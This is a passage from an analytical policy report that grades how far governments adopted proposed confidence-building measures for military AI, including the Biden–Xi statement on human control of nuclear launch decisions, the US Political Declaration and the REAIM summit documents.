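This was clearly a specified measure. It then stalled over cost-sharing and liability, among other issues, as Admiral James Ellis explained in Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences later called the centre "potentially pathbreaking, yet currently non-operational" in *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*. Its grade is 3, lapsed. A yes-or-no count of signed agreements would have recorded it as a success equal to the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

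The yearly returns under the BWC are the hardest of the four to grade. States agreed on them in 1986, and since then the forms and a 15 April deadline have made clear what each government should send. Participation has grown. CBW Events counted 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, from about three in five members. By 12 September 2025, 108 of 189 members had filed that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the small UN office that serves the treaty. Puscas's word for these returns, "rarely", no longer fits the total, though "inconsistently" still does. The head of the office told members in August 2025 that 63 states, exactly a third of the membership, had filed in each of the past six years and that 35 had never filed (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025).

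The returns are therefore at stage 4 for the regular filers and at stage 3 for the 35 states that belong to the treaty whose conferences specified the measure but have never filed. Reluctance is only part of the reason. The head of the office said that many national officials have no legal power to demand the information from other ministries, and that some lack staff or time. This looks like the unplanned kind of gap that Crilly and colleagues found in companies. The office has trained officials from 145 member states since 2022, and the number of states that have never filed has fallen from 62 in 2020. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the training helped.

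Stage 4, rather than 5, is a fair grade for the regular filers, with the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe. Members have revised the forms several times, most recently in 2011, and were still negotiating changes to the system in August 2026 (CBW Events, 2026, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*). But revising the forms doesn't show that members review what states write in them. In a 2024 survey of about 60 national officials, only 7 per cent, around four people, said they regularly read other countries' returns, and another 29 per cent said they never looked at them. In 2025 about 65 per cent of filers restricted their returns to other member states, which keeps outside experts from reviewing those returns instead. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists the lack of analysis among the system's main limits, along with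 doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate.

The returns have at least held up better than the diplomacy around them, reaching their record during a period of repeated Russian procedural objections. Members' annual meeting in December 2025 opened and closed on the same day because of these objections, which Russia had also raised in the two previous years, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

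The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, and ministers had spoken over it before February 2023. On 4 February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, and Beijing declined. The link rated a 4 before the shootdown, and the right grade from then until the two countries' defence ministers spoke again in April 2024 is "4, lapsed". "Refused" would be wrong because China turned down a call but never rejected the link itself.

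China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country has filed its BWC returns every year since 1989, yet China still refused a phone call during a dispute. Evidence that a channel works in quiet months, such as a list of contacts or a successful drill, is enough for stage 4, but it is weak evidence that anyone will answer in a crisis.

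## Human control over nuclear weapons and the Biden–Xi statement

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is the best-known evidence against the claim that governments ignored AI confidence-building measures. It came from the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and American experts had published proposals for such a commitment in early 2021. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of those proposals the presidents accepted.

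### The nuclear proposals of 2021

In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggested that nuclear powers could limit AI and automation in command systems, early warning and delivery vehicles. One of the two limits they worked out was an agreement on "positive human control" over every launch decision. It would rule out any automatic trigger, including a "dead hand", a system that retaliates by itself if an attack has killed the country's leaders.

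The other limit would ban nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft that return to base. It would not affect missiles and bombs, which fly to their targets without a crew. Horowitz and Scharre reasoned that a crew can physically stop a launch if the software fails or someone hacks the communications link.

They left the form of both limits open, from a treaty with verification to a shared statement of principles to a remark by one official. They cited Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and in 2019 rejected the idea of an American dead hand.

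Horowitz and Scharre also explained why a government might refuse. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want automatic retaliation, because an enemy who is sure of retaliation has less reason to strike. Its leaders would also be under less pressure to act on an ambiguous warning. Without such a system, they might strike first or launch on a false alarm. The Soviet Union reportedly built a semi-automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter.

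NSCAI's advice was narrower but more specific. It wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to include this in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, and then to press Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states for similar statements. It also recommended talks with Moscow and Beijing about AI in crises, and research into ways of verifying future agreements on AI weapons.

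The commission said in a footnote that AI should help warning systems detect launches and compare readings from several sensors, which might eliminate false alarms. Horowitz and Scharre advised more caution about using AI in early warning and in forecasting an enemy's behaviour.

Put together in their fullest form, the two sets of proposals have six elements:

- humans make every launch decision
- states limit AI in warning and planning systems
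- states keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft that return to base
- the rival powers make the commitment together
- officials follow it up in further talks
- each side has some way to check the other

### The words from Lima

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that military AI needs developing "in a prudent and responsible manner".

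The two governments published separate readouts and no joint document. The newsletter Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) sets them side by side. In the English version of China's readout, the sentence on nuclear weapons is the same as the White House's, except that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control rather than "affirmed" it. China's readout omits the White House's sentence on military AI.

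The Chinese text, as the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang filed it from Lima, reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The phrase is slightly ambiguous and can mean either that the two sides should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that they should uphold a decision that humans control the weapons' use. The official English translation follows the American meaning, but humans are in control under both readings.

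A day later, a Chinese spokesperson gave a fuller account in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed" for the nuclear commitment and includes the point about military AI. The two governments therefore agree on what their presidents accepted, so the statement does not need to be marked "one-sided".

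Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the statement's purpose to reporters: "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He was worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI.

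Sullivan said he was not predicting further steps beyond the statement and that China would decide for itself whether to take any. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement, he said he had received no assurances.

### What survived

The table compares the six elements with the Lima statement.

| Element | In the Lima statement | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans make every launch decision | Both presidents affirmed it | Yes |
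| Limits on AI in warning and planning | Absent | No |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that return to base | Absent | No |
| A commitment made together | Matching sentences in separate readouts | Yes |
| Follow-up talks on AI in nuclear operations | No meeting, date or office | No |
| A way to check | Absent | No |

Two of the six elements survived, so r = 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

Both of the kept elements are open to dispute. A leader who switched on a dead hand during a crisis could claim that a human had made the decision in advance. The CNAS proposal prevents this by ruling out automatic triggers, but the Lima sentence does not. The element still counts as kept because "human control over the decision" most naturally means that a person decides at the time of use.

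For the joint commitment, NSCAI asked only for "similar statements", and two matching readouts provide them. A grader who required a single agreed document would set r at 1/6 (about 0.17).

The score depends much more on which proposal it is measured against. NSCAI's recommendation on launch authority, taken alone, has four elements: a public American statement, its inclusion in the Nuclear Posture Review, a Chinese commitment and a Russian commitment. The Pentagon included such a statement in its 2022 review, and China made its commitment in Lima. Only the Russian commitment is missing, so r = 3/4 = 0.75. Governments thus came close to adopting the narrow proposal, but the full package lost most of its content.

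The working list also has a separate entry for the ban on uncrewed nuclear craft. Leaving the ban out of the package raises r only to 2/5.

### The other nuclear powers

The United States had committed itself to human control before Biden and Xi met in Lima. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence policy magazine, reports that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review pledged always to keep a human "in the loop" for the use of nuclear weapons. That year, the United States, Britain and France jointly stated the need to "maintain human control" of launches. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that the Biden administration also included a prohibition in a national security memorandum in October 2024.

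Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in Congress that would go further than the Lima statement. According to a 2025 analysis for the John Quincy Adams Society, an American foreign-policy group, the bill would require human oversight of every process that informs or executes a launch. That would include warning systems, which the two presidents left out. The analysis presents such a law as a CBM in itself, because the United States could pass it without waiting for China and use it to open deeper talks.

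Among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Russia has been the least willing to commit to human control over nuclear weapons. This became clear in spring 2026, when the treaty's members tried to agree on a text about human control at their review conference in New York.

The first draft of 6 May called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several wanted an explicit requirement that humans control decisions on using nuclear weapons, and several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command and control. A later version strengthened the wording to "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and added a reference to reducing AI risks.

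All of this disappeared from the third revision on 21 May. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) noted that day that the new draft mentioned only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia had called the reference to human control unnecessary. The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea had backed some version of the reference, and Cambodia had stressed that no state may delegate the decision to an automated system.

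The conference then failed for other reasons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft to a decision, and that he named a sentence about Iran as a very important reason for the impasse. The human-control wording would therefore probably have had no formal effect even if it had stayed in the draft. Its removal still shows what one nuclear power would not accept even in a non-binding form.

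Sethi and Samudra note that a Mexican resolution at the United Nations had made the same demand the previous autumn, and they infer more broadly that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. They identify only Russia as an objector, and InDepthNews (2026) likewise reports that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts. However, the supporters that Sethi and Samudra name do not include the United States or China, although both had endorsed nearly the same idea eighteen months earlier. Flatoff and Kimball add that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove from the draft specific steps to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The five are plausibly all reluctant to accept new obligations, but the reports do not show that all of them opposed this one.

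Russia called the sentence unnecessary, which is different from claiming a right to automate its nuclear weapons. It may have meant that humans already control them. That would not reassure anyone who remembers Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic launch system, and if it were true, Russia would have given up very little by making a public commitment.

### Was the statement worth making?

The obvious criticism of the Lima statement is that neither side had to give anything up. American policy already required a human decision, and Sullivan saw no imminent danger. Horowitz and Scharre had expected such a commitment to require little of either side, and reasoned that a rival's cheating would therefore do little harm. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it changes what states would have done without it, and by that definition the statement has almost none.

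It could still be useful if it changed what each government believed about the other. NSCAI argued that countries would have less incentive to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others were not building them. The commission compared this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so that confidence would make no difference. Game theorists call the situation NSCAI described an assurance game.

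Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a state scores 3 if both sides keep humans in control, 2 if it automates alone, 1 if both automate, and 0 if it alone shows restraint. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint. Then:

- restraint is worth 3p on average
- automation is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or p + 1

Restraint is the better choice when 3p is greater than p + 1, that is, when p is above one half. A statement that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore make restraint the better choice, even without inspections.

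The same model shows when a statement would fail. A state that badly fears losing its leaders might give automating alone a score of 4. Automation is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is greater than 3p for every value of p, so no assurance from a rival would change that state's choice. NSCAI conceded a similar point, that a political agreement probably could not sway leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out their orders.

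It is uncertain how much the Lima statement raised anyone's confidence that the other government keeps humans in control of nuclear weapons, because a government with a secret automated launch system could have agreed to it just as easily. China's commitment probably gave the United States more new information than the American commitment gave China. The United States had already published its policy, whereas NSCAI had written in 2021 that it was unclear whether China shared American concerns, and that Beijing had resisted a formal strategic dialogue for nearly a decade. Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before. When a reporter said that China had recently refused to sign a text from a summit in Seoul on keeping AI out of nuclear launches, he replied only that the two sides had lacked this agreement a year earlier and had it now.

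A more serious criticism concerns the systems that feed information to the person who decides. An AI program could combine satellite and radar data and mistakenly report an incoming attack, and a president with a few minutes to choose could order retaliation. A human would have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but on the basis of the machine's error. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the agreement encouraging but warns that the agreement overshadows this problem, since AI could give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

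The danger is plausible because people tend to trust automated advice too much, and because nuclear attacks are so rare that developers have little real data to train a warning system. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of an American attack was false, but he might have found a more persuasive system harder to doubt.

This does not mean governments should have accepted a limit on AI in warning systems. NSCAI's hope that AI could eliminate false alarms is also reasonable, and a program that notices when one sensor contradicts the others might have helped Petrov. The two 2021 proposals conflict on this point, so the omission may partly reflect real disagreement about what is safe. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which the US State Department sponsored, had already proposed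 CBMs for AI in nuclear command, control and communications that governments could have used.

Defenders of the Lima statement reply that it can lead to further agreements. The article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats it as evidence that Washington and Beijing share an interest in avoiding accidental war, and suggests they could also cooperate on agreements about human involvement in early warning. Sullivan hoped for something similar. But in New York in 2026, a broader group of states could not keep even the basic principle in a draft, which counts against this view.

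### The grade

The joint US–Chinese commitment is at stage 2 (endorsed). It falls short of stage 3 because the Lima sentence does not define how it applies to a dead hand or to any advance orders. Since then, neither government is publicly known to have published launch rules or briefed the other side, either of which would have met the test for stage 4. This grade does not take into account the US–China dialogue on AI that the White House announced in September 2026.

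None of the three marks applies to the United States or China. Both reported the commitment, and neither has publicly withdrawn it. Sullivan had no assurances from the next administration, but that is not evidence that the commitment lapsed.

Britain and France are also at stage 2 because of their 2022 statement with the United States. American policy on its own reaches stage 3, since a 2020 Pentagon handbook states that the president must authorise any use of nuclear weapons. Russia is marked "refused" because of its objection at the NPT conference.

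The proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft is at stage 1. American generals had spoken in favour of crewed nuclear bombers before 2021, but their remarks were not binding, and neither president mentioned the idea in the Lima readouts.

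## The US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Many more governments than the two that spoke in Lima have endorsed voluntary texts on military AI, most of them through two initiatives that began in The Hague in February 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) there on 15 and 16 February. On the second day, the US State Department announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), thanked the United States for having already responded to the summit's appeal.

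### Two versions of the Declaration

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the February text's twelve practices. Most concern how a military manages its own systems, such as legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training, testing throughout a system's life, and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The second practice called for states to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this a "cardinal proposal" of the document.

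The Declaration no longer included the nuclear practice when the United States opened it for endorsement in November 2023. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, report that American consultations with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion". This explanation is puzzling because Britain and France had already used the practice's wording in a 2022 joint paper with the United States. Other allies may have had doubts, or a general text on military AI may have seemed the wrong place for a nuclear promise.

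The February text's twelfth practice, continued discussion among endorsing states, moved to a separate set of commitments in November, which left ten measures. Some of the remaining wording also became looser. In February states were to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI, but the November text dropped "publish". It also omits "appropriate levels of human judgment" and any mention of discussions about applying the practices to exports of military AI.

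One change strengthened the Declaration. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, February's endorsers were to commit publicly to the practices, use them and promote them. November's endorsers also promised to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. That promise matters more for confidence-building than any of the ten measures, because the Declaration's other transparency provisions are internal to each state. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains that the measure on auditable methods and data is meant to let a state's own defence personnel audit them, not anyone outside its defence establishment. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the Declaration.

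Their commentary also shows that the Declaration required little change from the United States. The measure against unintended bias follows one of the Pentagon's ethical principles and closely resembles a NATO principle. The measure on senior oversight has a precedent in a Pentagon directive that already required senior reviews of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Declaration was therefore shallow for the United States, in Downs and colleagues' terms, though it may have been deeper for endorsing states that had no policy on military AI.

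### Endorsements, a plenary and a halt

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article for the American Society of International Law, noted at the end of October 2023 that the State Department had not yet announced any states endorsing the Declaration. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 on 1 November. The total reached 47 within about two weeks, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), and Su and colleagues give 58 for November 2024.

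An early list of endorsers from the U.S. State Department (2023) included countries as different as Germany, Libya, Malawi and Singapore. China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were not in the first group, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*. DailyAI guessed that China and Russia objected more to U.S. authorship than to the Declaration's content, and that Israel and Ukraine held back because they were already using AI in war. The guess about China is plausible, since China had endorsed the REAIM summit's text that February.

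The absence of China and Russia limits the Declaration's usefulness as a CBM, since CBMs are meant for rivals. Some endorsing states, such as Greece and Türkiye, have tense relations with each other. But the United States could learn nothing from the Declaration about how the Chinese or Russian military tests its AI.

The State Department hosted the endorsing states' first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Only 54 states had endorsed the Declaration by then, so a few governments apparently attended without having endorsed it. The participants planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States sharing the chairs.

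The day before the plenary, Shoker and colleagues proposed that the signatories exchange the results of red teaming and model evaluations, drawing on the expertise of the new American and British AI safety institutes. They argued that such results show what a model can do while revealing little about how its developers built it, which matters because even allies are reluctant to expose the design of a military system. This exchange would have made the promise to "release appropriate information" specific.

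The process stopped too soon to show whether governments wanted that. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (February 2026) reports that it stopped when the administration changed in 2025. The Trump administration is not publicly known to have withdrawn the American endorsement, so the Declaration is better described as dormant than dropped.

American policy has nevertheless moved away from the Declaration. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and allows "any lawful use" of AI without further constraints. The Declaration also required lawful use, but as one of ten measures. It had separate measures on training and testing because a system can be lawful to use even if its operators don't understand its limits.

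### Three summits, three documents

REAIM continued without American leadership, and each of its summits produced a non-binding document.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | Attending states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 to "more than 60" | About 80 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | 96 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
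| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | 85 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The figures for The Hague are the least certain. Hoekstra said more than 60 countries had endorsed the text, while the American Society of International Law's article gives 57 governments. Courthouse News reported that twenty attending nations had not signed that day, so roughly three-quarters of the 80 or so present endorsed it. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia. News reports sometimes wrongly say that China endorsed neither of the first two documents. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported that China signed in 2023 and advised working through the United Nations.

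China could sign the Call to Action without committing to much. The text (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) commits endorsers to "continuing the global dialogue" and invites states to cooperate and to build knowledge through research and training. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025) judged that it was "framed very broadly". The closest the Call to Action comes to a confidence-building measure is its invitation to share knowledge.

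The Seoul Blueprint went further. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as saying that governments were now "getting more towards action". He said the Blueprint covered risk assessments, human control and how states could take confidence-building measures. It listed twenty actions, but Just Security found it gave little detail on how to carry them out. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, stressed that the next step was to turn the principles into concrete actions, according to his ministry.

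The Blueprint also restored the sentence on nuclear weapons that the United States had cut from its Declaration ten months earlier. Asia Business Daily's *AI Military Use, Nuclear Use Decisions Must Be Controlled by Humans* (2024) reports that the drafters added a reference to the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, four nuclear-armed states endorsed the text: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. The promise was new only for Pakistan, which is not one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

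Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reported that China sent a delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministerial dialogue, but did not endorse the Blueprint. Just Security gives the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons as the main reason. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Seoul sentence is broader because it also covers actions that *inform* the decision, which could include early warning and intelligence analysis. China may have accepted the narrower promise because it did not cover those systems, or because it preferred to deal with Washington directly. Either way, a government's refusal to endorse a summit text is weak evidence of what it will accept elsewhere.

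At A Coruña the nuclear sentence disappeared again, but CBMs had a paragraph of their own. Under REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, states and other participants are to "undertake confidence-building measures on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", including by:

- sharing information on national policies, oversight, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, where security permits
- encouraging seminars, table-top exercises, workshops and exchanges of lessons learned
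- exploring visits to facilities or centres of excellence
- considering "crisis-communication arrangements" to reduce the risk of unintended escalation

Elsewhere the document recommends directories of contacts and a national official responsible for AI in each relevant department. It also recommends incident reporting, but lists it among national measures, so a state could comply by investigating its own accidents without telling other states. No other text endorsed by dozens of states comes closer to the CNAS and Puscas lists, but this one came from the summit with the fewest endorsements.

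### Why fewer governments signed

Support fell after the Seoul summit, though by less than the first reports suggested. On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending the A Coruña summit endorsed *Pathways to Action*. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, about a quarter fewer than in Seoul. The share of attending states that endorsed fell from 64 per cent in Seoul to 41 per cent on the day in A Coruña, and has since risen to 53 per cent if all 45 endorsers sent delegations.

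Delegates who spoke to Reuters partly blamed strains between Washington and its European allies, and the lists of signatories provide some evidence for this. Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia, NATO members that had endorsed the American Declaration, are absent from the Spanish list. A small ally that depends on American protection might avoid a text that Washington had declined to sign. But Britain, Canada, France and Germany all signed, and three absences are too few to confirm this explanation. RSIS also blames a loss of momentum after the organisers delayed the summit, which they had planned for the second half of 2025.

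Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, gave a different reason: some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. That would be an ordinary trade-off between how demanding a text is and how many states accept it. But this cannot be the full explanation, because *Pathways to Action* was more concrete than the Blueprint on information-sharing but dropped the Blueprint's most sensitive promise, on nuclear weapons. If that promise was China's main objection in Seoul, removing it should have made the new text easier to accept, yet China still stayed out.

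Brekelmans described governments as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not. The comparison fits limits on weapons but fits the CBMs in *Pathways to Action* poorly, because a government that explains its legal reviews or joins a table-top exercise gives up no capability, though it may fear revealing too much.

The American refusal fits a wider policy. According to Just Security, the Trump administration explained its October 2025 vote against a UN resolution on military AI by warning against "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. This objection to multilateral rule-making would not apply to a telephone line between two defence ministries.

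Some governments and campaigners have the opposite worry, that voluntary texts are too weak. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the American Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", because it offered best practices instead of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Puscas reports that some states in the UN talks on such weapons have stressed that CBMs must not replace a binding agreement. But some governments that want a treaty have also joined voluntary efforts. Austria and Chile, which joined Brazil in 2018 in proposing negotiations on a legally binding text, have both endorsed *Pathways to Action*, and Austria took on a working group under the Declaration.

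### What the documents took from the proposals

The table compares the November 2023 Declaration and the REAIM documents with the working list of eighteen proposed measures. "By name" means the text contains the measure itself, even if weakly worded. "In spirit" means the text contains a related step that a government could take without carrying out the measure.

| No. | Measure | Declaration | REAIM documents |
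|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crisis hotline that covers AI incidents | Absent | By name, as an arrangement to consider |
| 2 | Regular official or military talks | By name | By name |
| 6 | Written code or joint declaration | By name | By name |
| 7 | Human control over nuclear launch decisions | In the February text only | In the Blueprint only |
| 9 | Publication of testing procedures | In spirit | In spirit |
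| 10 | International standards for testing and safety | In spirit | In spirit |
| 11 | Publication of methods for legal review | In spirit | By name, as information-sharing |
| 13 | International civilian research on AI safety | Absent | In spirit |
| 14 | Sharing of information about AI incidents | Absent | In spirit |
| 15 | Model and system cards | In spirit | In spirit |
| 17 | Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Absent | By name, table-top exercises only |

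The Declaration as endorsed contains two of the eighteen measures by name and four in spirit. The REAIM documents contain six by name and five in spirit. For example, both initiatives call for militaries to test their systems rigorously, but neither sets a common testing standard, so each state can decide what counts as rigorous.

Seven of the proposed measures appear in neither initiative. Three of them cover encounters between rival forces: rules of behaviour for autonomous systems, markings that show a system's autonomy, and areas closed to such systems. These three most directly address incidents such as a drone firing on a neighbour's troops and leaving both sides unsure why. Both initiatives concentrate instead on how a state builds and supervises its own AI, which helps prevent such an accident but does little to help a commander on the other side interpret it. The other four missing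 measures are the ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft, a UN expert group on AI confidence-building measures, content provenance, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations.

The recommendations of REAIM's own expert commission fared only slightly better. RSIS finds that *Pathways to Action* includes two of the commission's five core recommendations, one on following ethical principles and international law and the other on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. The document leaves out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent dialogue between states and a central network of experts. Weighting the five equally gives r = 2/5, or 0.4. This slightly understates adoption, since the document's centres of excellence and knowledge-sharing hubs would serve some of the functions of an expert network.

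RSIS thinks the nuclear omission is unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That is a good explanation for the absence of a binding promise, but it does not explain why the voluntary sentence from Seoul was also dropped, even though Britain, France and Pakistan had all endorsed it and went on to sign *Pathways to Action*.

### Whether principles and meetings build confidence

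The case against counting these documents as CBMs starts from the standard definition, which Puscas takes from the UN's disarmament office. It defines CBMs as "planned procedures" to prevent hostilities, avert escalation and build trust, and Puscas adds that states must develop and apply them jointly. A principle such as "exercise appropriate care" is not a procedure, and a rival cannot observe whether anyone follows it. Six of the Declaration's ten measures depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks defend the word in the measure on testing, because a faulty payroll program and a faulty missile call for different amounts of testing. That is sensible engineering, but a foreign ministry could not use such wording to show that another state had broken its promise.

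The Declaration's lack of procedure is clearest in its promise to release information, which sets no date, form or recipient. The Biological Weapons Convention's returns have all three, so its members know that 35 states have never filed. Shoker and colleagues give the example of a Cold War data exchange under which Russia continued to share information about missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine. American officials could take some reassurance from notices that arrived on schedule, and would have known if the notices stopped.

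Romansky defends a broader view. One typology separates capability-based CBMs, such as data exchange and verification, from behaviour-based ones, such as crisis hotlines and structured dialogues. On this view, open-ended talks have value as a process because they often open the diplomatic channels that later measures need. REAIM's history gives this some support. Its first document offered general dialogue, and its third, three years later, recommended visits, exercises and crisis communication. The REAIM (2026) programme for A Coruña included a session on developing CBMs for military AI. One panellist, Lauren Kahn, criticised the great powers' detachment in an article that same month. UNIDIR (2026) reports that it discussed good practices for CBMs with Tsinghua University at the summit. Tsinghua runs an unofficial US–China dialogue with the Brookings Institution.

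The broad view is right about meetings but wrong about principles. CNAS, NSCAI and Puscas all proposed regular talks between officials, which are a planned procedure, so the Declaration's plenary and working groups count as a measure put into operation, however briefly. A list of good practices counts only as a code of conduct, the one measure that consists of a text. Otherwise, governments could get credit for standards, published procedures and system cards by writing a single broad sentence about careful testing.

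The meetings also differed somewhat from those proposed. NSCAI wanted the United States to discuss AI risks with its competitors, and CNAS wanted direct contact between militaries. The Declaration's plenary brought together states that had endorsed an American text. The REAIM summits included both American and Chinese delegations, but alongside scores of other governments, companies and academics. Ministers at conferences like these are more likely to give speeches than to explain accidents.

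### The grades

| Initiative | Measure | Stage | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Written code (6) | 2 for the 58 endorsing states | None |
| Political Declaration | Regular talks (2) | 4 for the endorsing states | Lapsed |
| REAIM documents | Written code (6) | 2 for the endorsing states | Refused: China in 2024 and 2026, the United States in 2026 |
| REAIM summits | Regular talks (2) | 4 for the states that attend | None |
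| *Blueprint for Action* | Human control over nuclear launches (7) | 2 for Pakistan, which had no earlier grade | None |
| *Pathways to Action* | Methods for legal review (11) | 2 for the endorsing states | None |
| *Pathways to Action* | Hotline (1) and table-top exercises (17) | 1 | None |

Both codes stop at stage 2 because a rival could not tell from either text whether a state had broken its promise. The United States keeps its 2 for the Declaration because it has not renounced the text. The "lapsed" mark applies to the talks it stopped hosting. China keeps its 2 for the Call to Action because it has not publicly withdrawn its endorsement. China's refusal of the broader nuclear sentence in Seoul does not change its grade for Lima.

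The score of 2 for legal reviews is generous, because *Pathways to Action* only invites states to share their methods, which a stricter grader would call a mention. Hotlines and table-top exercises get a 1 because governments agreed only to consider hotlines and to encourage the exercises.

The 4 for the REAIM summits could soon need a "lapsed" mark. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told the summit in A Coruña that the series was at an "inflection point" as UN processes on military AI grew, and the meeting ended without an announcement of a fourth summit.

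## The United Nations resolutions on military AI

The UN processes that Geiss had in mind run mainly through the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto. Since December 2023 the Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human input, on military AI in general, and on AI in the systems that carry warnings and orders for nuclear weapons. Russia, which the REAIM organisers did not invite to The Hague, votes on these resolutions.

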